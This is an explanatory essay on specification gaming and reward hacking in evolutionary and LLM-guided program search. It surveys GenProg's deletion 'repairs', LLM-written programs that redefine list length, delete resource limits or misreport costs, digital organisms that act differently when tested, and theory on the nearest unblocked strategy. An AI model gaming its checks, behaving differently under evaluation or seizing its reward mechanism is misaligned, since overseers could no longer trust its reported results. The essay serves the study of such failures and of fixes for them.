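*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes one of the first programs that GenProg repaired, a small web server called nullhttpd. The server had five tests, such as fetching a page, and a bug that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg removed support for POST, and the resulting server passed all five tests and a sixth that checked for the attack. A careful fix would also have passed all six, but deleting code is an easier change to find. After the researchers added another test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

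### Three exploits in GenProg

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked that no number in the output was larger than the one after it, but they didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

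In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files and output nothing, and the comparison code gave it a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues add that every other candidate then got a perfect score too, because the evaluator used the same files for all of them. The exploit therefore left selection with no basis for choosing between candidates, without having to spread through the population.

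The third exploit got around a limit that the researchers had added by hand. Edited programs can run forever, so the researchers limited how much processor time each candidate could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program waits without computing anything, so it uses almost no processor time, and lowering the limit would not have helped. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both infinite loops and sleeping programs. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report how the sleeping programs scored on the other tests.

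Other candidates disrupted the experiments without gaining anything obvious. Some killed the shell that had launched them, and some emailed developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned the researchers about spamming.

### How many repairs were correct

Lehman and colleagues write that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in all three cases. GenProg's developers had reported 414 repairs, covering 55 of the 105 defects in their benchmark, but Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found far fewer successes when they checked the published repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and examined every repair that passed. They did the same for two related systems, AE and RSRepair. RSRepair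 searches at random instead of evolving its repairs.

| System | Repairs checked | Passed all tests | Correct | Passed, but only removed functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg accepted 304 repairs that gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests it used to judge them. Many of the test scripts did not check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. Of the 155 libtiff repairs that GenProg accepted, 137 produced incorrect output.

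The tests for the programming language PHP had a different fault. The test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the modified version of PHP being tested. GenProg then read only the upper eight bits of the resulting status code. These bits stay at zero when a program crashes, so GenProg could count a crash as a pass. Weimer's talk describes a "repair" of this kind that made PHP crash every time.

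Only 5 of the 110 repairs that passed all the tests were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 defects. All five only removed functionality, as did 99 of the incorrect repairs. Some of these 99 removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Repairs to the compression program gzip impaired or removed the feature they were supposed to fix.

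Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found repairs that passed all the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct repairs for 3, compared with GenProg's 2. GenProg's more elaborate edits therefore gave it no advantage on this benchmark. The table also shows that RSRepair's random search produced mostly deletions, so evolution was not the main problem. Deletions are easy to find, and removing a feature that nothing else tested was enough to pass all the tests.

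The fitness function gave evolution little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so if a program had 100 tests, the buggy version scored 99, a finished repair scored 100, and a half-finished repair could not score anything in between. Qi and colleagues note that a genetic search can easily become random under these conditions.

To see whether better tests would help, they corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect repairs, and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced those repairs. It generated 13 new repairs for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added a test for each of those defects, it generated none. One explanation is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct repair. A later system's search space contained correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could produce only 3 of those repairs.

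Le Goues and colleagues, who designed GenProg, defend some of the deletions. One repair to the directory server OpenLDAP removed a faulty loop, which limited request tags to 127 values. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the limit made no practical difference. They also replayed about 12,000 real PHP requests on a server where a repair had closed a security hole by disabling some text replacements. The share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. They argue that such a repair may be acceptable when the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available.

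That is a reasonable argument for an emergency fix, but it barely changes the count. Qi and colleagues had a test that each incorrect repair failed, so they did not reject repairs merely for differing from the developers' code. However, their figures come from one benchmark, and 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs.

### A list with its own definition of length

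GenProg reuses code already in the program, whereas a language model can write new code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment had a problem description, a starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify.

That restriction did not prevent the program with the redefined list. Python finds an object's length by running the object's own code, so a program can define a list type that reports any length. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible without putting any two too close together, and the evaluator checks every distance and then uses the list's length as the score. A list of ten well-spaced points could pass the distance check and report a length of one million, whereas an evaluator that counted the points itself would get ten. The evaluation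 function would be unchanged, but it would be running code that the candidate had supplied, as GenProg's PHP test script did.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a separate model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. This caught common problems, but new exploits still appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The paper does not count how many of the 2,300 experiments these exploits affected.

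One of the mathematicians also had trouble with a penalty. The aim was to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. The search made little progress, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions, with a high penalty for each missed edge. If the search minimizes the number of hyperplanes plus *w* for each missed edge, five hyperplanes that miss one edge beat six that miss none whenever *w* is below 1. The mathematician warned that a 99% solution to this kind of problem is very different from a complete one. Users could also track the best score with no violations, which would show whether the leading program had solved the problem or only incurred a small penalty.

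### Limits and workloads that nobody checked

Other exploits in LLM-guided search are much simpler. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for saving memory in language models. As a model processes a prompt, it stores data about every token in a KV cache. An eviction policy decides which tokens to keep within a fixed budget, and its score depends on how well the model answers questions using the remaining data.

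One mutation deleted a short piece of code that cut a list of tokens down to the budgeted number, *k*. The resulting policy kept every token and got a high score. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 88% compression, the budget would be about 490 tokens. At that compression, the best policy in the study scored below the uncompressed cache in all four combinations of model and prompt length, so a policy that kept every token would have beaten it. The evaluator measured the answers correctly, but it relied on the candidate's own code to enforce the budget.

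Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator so that policies that choose tokens one at a time must keep exactly the budgeted number of distinct tokens. It rejects any other number as invalid instead of subtracting points. Policies that keep whole blocks of tokens can't always match the budget exactly, so the evaluator requires only that their tokens be distinct and within the prompt, and that they keep the same number for every prompt in a batch. A policy that kept every token would meet those conditions, so preventing this depends on the code that sets the number of blocks.

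Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, report several exploits from tasks in computer systems research. One task was to balance the load across graphics processors running a language model's many "experts", parts that each process some of the tokens. The evaluator measured balance by dividing the average load per processor by the highest load on any one processor, so a perfectly even spread scored 1. The overall score also counted speed. One program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

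A program can improve its load-balancing score by leaving out work. Suppose five experts have loads of 70, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and a program must place them on four processors without splitting any load. Balance is the average processor load divided by the highest. The average is 27.5 and the highest is at least 70, so the best possible balance is 0.39. If the program leaves out the busiest expert, each processor has a load of 10 and the balance is a perfect 1. Cheng and colleagues fixed their evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Evolution also produced a useful algorithm for this task, which matched the balance of a proprietary one and ran in 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

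In the Cloudcast task, programs had to send data between cloud regions cheaply, and one cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. In the Prism task, programs had to place language models on graphics processors with limited memory. One program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and continued without a limit. Both exploits arose when the language model writing the programs could rewrite the whole file instead of only a marked section.

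### An audit of 600 runs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much exploits had distorted a set of results. They tested whether evolution beats asking a language model for many independent programs when both use the same number of tokens. They ran three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each method on each task. For comparison, they asked the same model, GPT-5 mini, for 8,000 programs per task, giving it only the task description.

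They then checked the leading programs and reran any whose logs did not show whether they had done the whole task. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the work.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 |
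| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No such program | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No such program | 0 of 120 |

The last two tasks are geometry problems, and their evaluators checked the outputs. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejected any answer that didn't put every point inside the triangle.

The most damaging exploit was in transaction scheduling, where the task is to order a batch of database transactions so that they finish quickly. The exploit was to schedule only three of the transactions, which presumably finish very quickly. It scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score.

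Only 3 of the 120 runs (2.5%) ended with this exploit, but researchers usually report the best program from many runs. At that rate, a set of 40 runs has a 64% chance of producing the exploit at least once. The exploit then becomes the reported result, because no complete schedule scores nearly as high.

Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best schedule appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best from independent sampling. Afterwards the ratio was 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because its winning programs had all scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's apparent lead over the other two methods came entirely from the exploit. Adjusting for token use would not have revealed this, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early, using few tokens, and its ratio was 5.06 with or without the adjustment.

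One of the Cloudcast exploits was harder to detect. The simulator calculated each plan's cost from prices in the plan itself instead of prices in the real network, so a plan could deliver all the data and still understate its cost. Running the program again gave the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the plan with the real network. Removing one winner that used this exploit lowered EvoX's advantage on this task from 8% to 5%. Removing the plans that sent no data changed almost nothing because they had never led.

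The PRISM exploit was the most common but did not harm the results. The logs already recorded the share of requests each program served, and Oved and colleagues used it to exclude programs that served too few. Without this check, programs that served 2% of requests would have won under all three methods.

After the audit, evolution's average advantage over sampling across the 15 combinations was 7% at equal token cost. It would have been about 35% with the two transaction-scheduling exploits and the false price left in. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 combinations, including one where it did slightly worse than sampling, and 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. These margins depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on transaction scheduling, Cloudcast and PRISM was 30%, even after the same checks.

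The audit covers only the failures that its checks could detect. It also classifies each run by its best program, so the table omits exploits that appeared during a run but lost to a better program.

### Exploits that need several edits

Most of these exploits did not require a language model. The change to the cache policy deleted a few characters of code, much as GenProg's deletions did. Scheduling three transactions out of 300 is close to returning an empty list. In 2013 Weimer advised researchers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. Submitting a plan that sent no data would have exposed one of the Cloudcast faults before any evolution began. But this kind of check would not reveal a false price or a redefined length, because programs that use them can look as if they have done the work.

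The deleted memory limit shows more clearly what a language model adds. It required removing the variable and catching the resulting error, and a language model can make both changes in one rewrite. If random mutation made each change in one candidate out of a thousand, both would appear together in about one in a million. The changes could also arise one after the other, but removing the variable first would make the program fail, so selection would probably discard it. The error-catching code would have to come first and survive without improving the score, since it would have no effect while the variable was still there.

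Cheng and colleagues explain that the model's prompt can also include the code of the simulator that evaluates its programs, along with the problem and earlier programs. GenProg's mutations used no information about how the tests were written, so its search could find a loophole only by trying it. If a simulator's code shows that it takes prices from the submitted plan, a model given that code might write a plan with low prices. None of these studies compared runs with and without the scoring code in the prompt, so they do not show how often this happens.

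The choice of model may matter too. When Oved and colleagues repeated transaction scheduling with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. If Gemini's exploit rate were 2.5%, like GPT-5 mini's, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no exploits in 118 runs. On Cloudcast, however, three of Gemini's winning programs misreported their price.

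## What happens after an exploit is patched

After a designer patches an exploit, the search may find the intended behaviour or another exploit. Peter Krcah, Charles Ofria and William Punch each patched an experiment and then had to deal with a second exploit. Lehman and colleagues collected their accounts.

### Creatures that scored for jumping

Krcah evolved simulated creatures like those of Sims to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of mass reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced tall towers that stood still, because a tower's centre of mass is high to begin with. If a jumper's centre of mass starts halfway up its body, it scores about 14.5 cm, while a uniform tower 30 cm tall scores 15 cm without moving.

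Krcah then scored each creature on how far from the ground it raised the block that had been lowest at the start. A tower's bottom block never leaves the ground, so towers now scored zero. But some of the creatures that evolved under the new score were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times the earlier jump. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. Ten times the earlier jump is about 70 cm, and a pole that long could raise its foot to that height just by turning upside down.

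The table gives rough scores in centimetres for four bodies under Krcah's two formulas and a third he could have tried. The jumper has the dimensions of his real creatures, and the other sizes are invented. The pole carries most of its weight near the top.

| Body | Peak height of centre of mass | Peak height of lowest block | Rise of centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
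| Static tower, 100 cm tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Somersaulting pole, 70 cm tall | 60 | 70 | about 0 |
| Folded body that stands up to 60 cm | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The third formula stops both of Krcah's exploits, but it rewards a folded body for standing up. Measuring the rise from the moment the creature leaves the ground would prevent this. A tall body might then score by falling over and bouncing, so Krcah would probably also need something like Sims's settling phase. Lehman and colleagues end their account with the somersaults.

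### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could perform tasks that made their code run faster, so they copied themselves sooner. To separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations, he tried to prevent replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

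Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then, outside it, replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria's first patch gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

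A simple model shows why this paid. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability *q*, and the test gives it one opportunity. It passes with probability 1 − *q* and afterwards gets a fraction *q* of the task's full benefit, so its expected benefit is

*q*(1 − *q*)

This average benefit is highest when *q* is one half, where it equals a quarter of the full benefit. Testing each mutant ten times would change the formula to *q*(1 − *q*)¹⁰, which peaks at about 3.5% of the full benefit when *q* is 1/11. Repeated testing would therefore weaken the exploit without removing it. The small average also understates the exploit's effect, because a single mutant that gets through can start a lineage of faster replicators.

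The patch that worked measured organisms in the environment where they lived, rather than in a separate test environment. Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer avoid deletion by replicating slowly only during tests.

### Carbon atoms in one place

Punch was working with physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms. Evolution found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point.

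Counting pairs of atoms suggests how large the advantage could have been. Each of the 60 atoms in a buckyball has three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds. But 60 atoms form 1,770 pairs, and every pair overlaps if the atoms are all at one point. If the model gave each overlapping pair just the energy of an ordinary bond, the impossible arrangement would score almost 20 times as well as the buckyball.

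The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists then patched the model to keep atoms apart. The algorithm again found arrangements with very low energy, but these violated another physical law, which Lehman and colleagues do not name. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### Requirements that nobody had stated

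The physicists working with Punch knew that two atoms cannot occupy the same point, but had not written this into the model. Other experts have left out requirements that seemed just as obvious to them.

The lens more than 20 metres thick came from the monochromatic quartet, a problem that the organisers of a 1990 lens design conference set as a friendly competition. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) compares the entries by the size of the blurred spot each makes from a point of light. The best human entry had a spot of 0.00218 mm. The best evolved system had a spot of 0.00167 mm, which is 23% smaller, but the system was 23 metres long. Lehman and colleagues put its advantage at a factor of two, but that figure may belong to a different lens from the same project.

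Whether the long lens was an exploit depends on what the problem was for. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) describes an earlier solution to the same problem and says that it might not be practical either, since the problem did not require a practical lens. If the competition was a test of optimisation methods, the long lens was a valid answer. Anyone who wanted to build the lens would have needed to limit its length.

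The second lens came from a real project. Its specification did limit the length, requiring less than 44 mm from the first lens to the detector. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, found that the evolved design met the specification and made a spot about half as large as the human experts' design did. They then simulated building each design 20 times with ordinary manufacturing errors, such as lenses slightly too thick or off centre.

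| Effect of manufacturing errors | Human design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in spot size | 300% | 850% |
| Largest increase in spot size | 500% | 1,900% |
| Spot size in 90% of systems | below 32 µm | below 63 µm |

The evolved lens lost its advantage because its score had not measured sensitivity to these errors. An optical designer would have avoided some of its shapes from experience, though Thibault and colleagues admit that lens shape is hard to quantify. They suggest making sensitivity a separate objective. The group had already made cost a separate objective, and Gagné and colleagues report that evolution then found designs estimated to be significantly cheaper than the experts' design.

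Marc Schoenauer and colleagues had a similar problem in geophysics when they tried to work out the arrangement of underground rocks from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each layout with a standard geological criterion for how well the waves aligned. Some evolved layouts scored very highly but consisted of chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. Lehman and colleagues quote an expert's verdict, from *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept such layouts.

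A later thesis that Schoenauer supervised, *Application des algorithmes évolutionnaires à la détermination de modèles de vitesse* (Singh, 2006), explains why a good score was not enough. A correct model of the ground should give the same picture at every distance between explosion and recording instrument. But Singh notes that this agreement does not usually determine the right wave speeds, and that few of the possible models are geologically acceptable.

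Singh therefore tried searching only among layouts whose layers kept their length and thickness when they folded. This produced plausible layouts, but he could not connect this search to the one for wave speeds, so he used a plain grid for the wave speeds and smoothed it along the layers. The method gave satisfactory results on realistic synthetic data. On real data from the North Sea, it failed on a salt dome but gave a good image of the dome's surroundings. *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, a later paper, also built in the rule that wave speed increases with depth.

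### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers expect patches to lead to new exploits, a problem they call the "nearest unblocked strategy". When the highest-scoring behaviour is unwanted and the designer adds a penalty for it, the search finds the highest-scoring behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover. This is often a close variant of the first, because whatever made the first behaviour score well probably also makes similar behaviours score well.

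If Krcah had kept his first score and heavily penalised any body taller than one metre, a 99 cm tower would still have scored 49.5, far above the jumper's 14.5. To make the jumper win, he would have needed a limit below 29 cm, which he could have chosen only if he already knew how well a creature that really jumped could score. That limit would also have ruled out tall creatures that could jump.

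The argument holds only under three conditions. First, the search must favour anything that meets the criterion, regardless of how. Second, there must be too many possible behaviours for the designer to list everything similar to the banned one. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) fails this condition because a player barred from the centre has no other square that works the same way. Third, the designer must lack an exact test of what they want. Chess programs do not need endless patches against bad moves, because checkmate defines winning exactly.

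Any evolutionary algorithm meets the first condition, and Krcah's and Punch's experiments also met the other two. Ofria's experiment is the most informative because he could state his goal exactly, which was that no organism should replicate faster than its ancestors. His first two tests measured a substitute for that goal, and organisms evolved to do well on the substitute. The cycle of exploits and patches ended when he measured his actual goal, as we would expect from the argument.

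Some of these exploits were closer to the patched ones than others. Organisms that performed a task half the time differed only slightly from organisms that never performed it during the test. Krcah's second exploit, a somersaulting pole, moved quite differently from the static towers. It also appeared in a new set of experiments, so it probably did not descend from them. But both exploits got their score from the body's starting height. Krcah's patch stopped towers from using that height but left it available to poles.

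Patching rules written for people can also create new exploits. Around 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. It searched for designs using rules of thumb that it could also revise. The game required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel ships. Eurisko used warships for this, and they swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed the swaps for the 1982 tournament, but Lenat reported that the revised rules created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

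### Patches that held

Other patches worked at the first attempt. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ended their exploit by randomising the order of food and poison. Sims's settling phase stopped his falling towers, and the developers of NERO fixed the bug that let robots walk up walls. Each patch removed the source of the unearned score rather than blocking one way of collecting it.

Randomizing the order of food and poison is the clearest example of a patch that blocks a whole class of exploits. If the two are equally likely, a network that ignores the objects will be right half the time on average, however it uses its earlier results. The patch made every strategy of that kind useless, including ones nobody had thought of. Krcah's patch made only towers useless, and Punch's physicists only prevented atoms from overlapping, which left any other errors in their model in place.

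Before running the search again, a designer can work out the best score available to a candidate that does not attempt the task. When the order is random, that score is about 50% correct, which a network that learns can beat. Under Krcah's second score, it was at least 70 cm, ten times what a creature that actually jumped could manage. The calculation covers only the exploits the designer thinks of, and Krcah may well not have thought of a somersaulting pole.

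There is also little evidence that these patches kept working. The accounts end when the researchers were satisfied, and a longer run or a different task might have produced another exploit. Sims later made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, and some evolved to be very tall and won by falling on it, so he made taller creatures start further back.

A patch can also stop an exploit without producing the intended result. After Qi and colleagues added enough tests to reject GenProg's wrong repairs, GenProg produced no repairs. By contrast, Ellefsen's networks could learn and NERO's robots could walk round a wall, so the search had a better solution to find once the exploit was gone.

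### Learning a general rule from patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed using patches as examples to teach a system what its designers object to. He describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designer forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the designer forbids that too. After several patches, the robot could infer that it should not break vases of any colour. Armstrong notes that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any position and any light.

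He hoped that a sufficiently varied set of patches might teach a system restrictions that none of the patches mentioned, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether this was possible, and said the system might instead learn to manipulate the person giving the examples.

A patch can fail even when it is written as a general rule. One reply to Armstrong's vase example was that no sensible designer would write a rule about only white vases. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that blue ones may be broken, and an engineer would write an equally general patch. But the vases were only an illustration, and real cases are harder. Krcah's second score was a reasonable attempt at a general definition of jumping, and it still failed.

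Another reply was that learning systems tend to favour simple models. "Do not break vases" is simpler than a rule that exempts every vase colour not yet mentioned, so the system should learn the general rule by default. This works only where the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data. If a person presses a button to give a reward, the simplest explanation of the data may be that reward comes from the button, and a system that learned this would have an incentive to seize the button.

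A few examples of exploits can fit more than one rule. A learner given Krcah's tower and somersaulting pole as unacceptable examples could infer either that tall bodies are forbidden or that a creature must push itself off the ground with its muscles. The first rule would let a short folded body score by standing up and would reject a tall creature that jumped well. More examples would help, but a designer can supply them only after an exploit has appeared or someone has thought of it.

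People who doubt that patches can work also doubt that a rule learned from examples can. They argue that human values have so many independent parts that no manageable set of examples covers them all, and that each time a system gains new options, it reaches some part the examples missed. Evolution adds another problem, because the learned rule would become part of the evaluator. Selection would then favour candidates that the rule wrongly accepted, just as it favours candidates that exploit a faulty simulator.

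### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several qualities of the world but includes only some of them in the score. The designer's utility increases with every quality, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An optimiser raises the score step by step until the score is as close to its maximum as those resources allow.

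Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score includes only A and B. The starting values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | A and B | C and D | Score (A + B) | Utility |
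|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because A and B are scarce and the system gives up little to increase them. Further optimisation does harm and eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The score rises throughout, so the designer can't use it to tell when to stop.

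Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every quality left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a quality that is in the score, which would raise the total. In the table, the lowest value is zero, which limits the damage.

Their main theorem covers qualities that can fall much further. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of a quality adds less value and is harder to produce than the last. Fully optimising any fixed score that omits a quality then brings utility below any given level,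 provided the omitted quality can fall low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete score does not have this effect.

The theorem applies to any optimisation method, including evolution, that keeps raising the score towards its maximum, but real evolutionary runs often get stuck or stop after a fixed number of generations. The model also assumes that every quality left out of the score uses up resources. This fits the 23-metre lens, whose score included sharpness but not length. The blimp that evolved for speed alone is an exception, because keeping off the walls made it faster even though the score did not include it. The model also assumes that the score measures something the designer values, so it does not apply to a simulator that computes forces wrongly or to a tower that gets a score for jumping.

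One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to keep the omitted qualities constant, so that every gain in the score is a gain in utility. If A and B each started at 1 and C and D were fixed at 5, A and B could rise to 5, and utility would rise from 12 to 20. But in the table's starting position, C and D already use all the spare resources, so A and B could not both rise. The optimiser would also need a list of the qualities to leave alone, and the designer may not have a complete one.

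The other remedy is to keep changing the score so that it includes the qualities that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. In the table these are A and B until all four qualities reach 5, when the designer should stop. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If it can waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of C for a tiny gain in A. Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. The score then contains only the qualities that currently give the most and the least utility for their resources, and the rest stay constant.

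Patching a fitness function between runs resembles this second remedy, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a designer who can see the level of every quality and knows what each is worth. Thibault and colleagues learned how sensitive the evolved lens was only by running a separate analysis after the search.

### When one score can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a substitute score can never lower the true one. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and call two scores hackable if any policy ranks higher than another on one score but lower on the other. Ties do not count, so a substitute may ignore differences between policies as long as it never reverses one.

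Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the rooms' values in that order.

| True values | Values in the substitute | Hackable? | Pair ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen |

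In the second row, the substitute ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the other two are worth twice as much. The last two rows show that a small change in true values can make a safe substitute unsafe. When the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the substitute still ranks the pair higher.

Even the safe substitute in the first row fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one time in ten and otherwise does nothing scores 0.1 on both measures. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true score of 1 but scores 0 on the substitute, so the substitute ranks it below the robot that rarely works. If the first robot always cleaned the attic, their true scores would be tied, but even a small chance of it doing nothing makes the substitute's ranking the reverse of the true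 one.

Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if policies can include any mixture of random choices, two scores are safe substitutes only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same is true if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the substitute, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, because each of these sets still contains every small variation of some policy. But if a finite set contains policies that actually behave differently, every true score has at least one safe substitute that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

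The proofs make no assumption about how the search moves between policies, so they can cover evolution. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a score that adds up rewards over time. Krcah's scores do not fit this form because they were the highest value reached during a test, not a sum. Evolved programs with a size limit and no randomness form a finite set, so the more hopeful theorem can apply to them, but it guarantees only that some safe substitute exists, not that the designer's score is one. A neural network with continuously adjustable weights can produce infinitely many policies, but a small network may still not produce every variation that the negative theorem requires.

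Where the negative theorem applies, each patch may correct some reversed pairs, but others will remain until the score ranks every policy correctly. The search may never encounter them, however. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts good behavior that scores badly as well as bad behavior that scores well. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle find a way to solve climate change that scores badly on washing dishes. That would make its score hackable, but nobody would worry about it. They also write that a hackable score is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

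Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the substitute to be correlated with the true score under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the substitute has a lower true score than the base policy. In the last row of the table, cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both the substitute and the true values. This pair is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw's. Krcah's second score would fail such a test, because the somersaulting pole scores higher than his 7 cm jumpers but barely jumps.

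*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Laidlaw's definition to a method for correcting a faulty reward. It proves that the repaired reward is not hackable under that definition, so the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the base policy. If this guarantee carried over to Krcah's experiment, with the 7 cm jumpers as the baseline, the highest-scoring creature would jump at least 7 cm, even if the repaired score still contained errors.

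## Ways to constrain evolution without another penalty

A designer can constrain evolution without adding another term to the score by changing how the algorithm ranks candidates, what it searches for, how the evaluator tests candidates, or which code they may alter. Researchers have measured how a few of these methods affect exploits and recommend the rest from experience.

### Ranking candidates without a weight

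Feasibility rules compare two candidates at a time and never add reward and violation together. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) credits them to Deb and calls them one of the most popular techniques of their kind. They work as follows:

- If both candidates obey the constraints, the one with the higher reward wins.
- If only one obeys them, that one wins.
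- If neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins.

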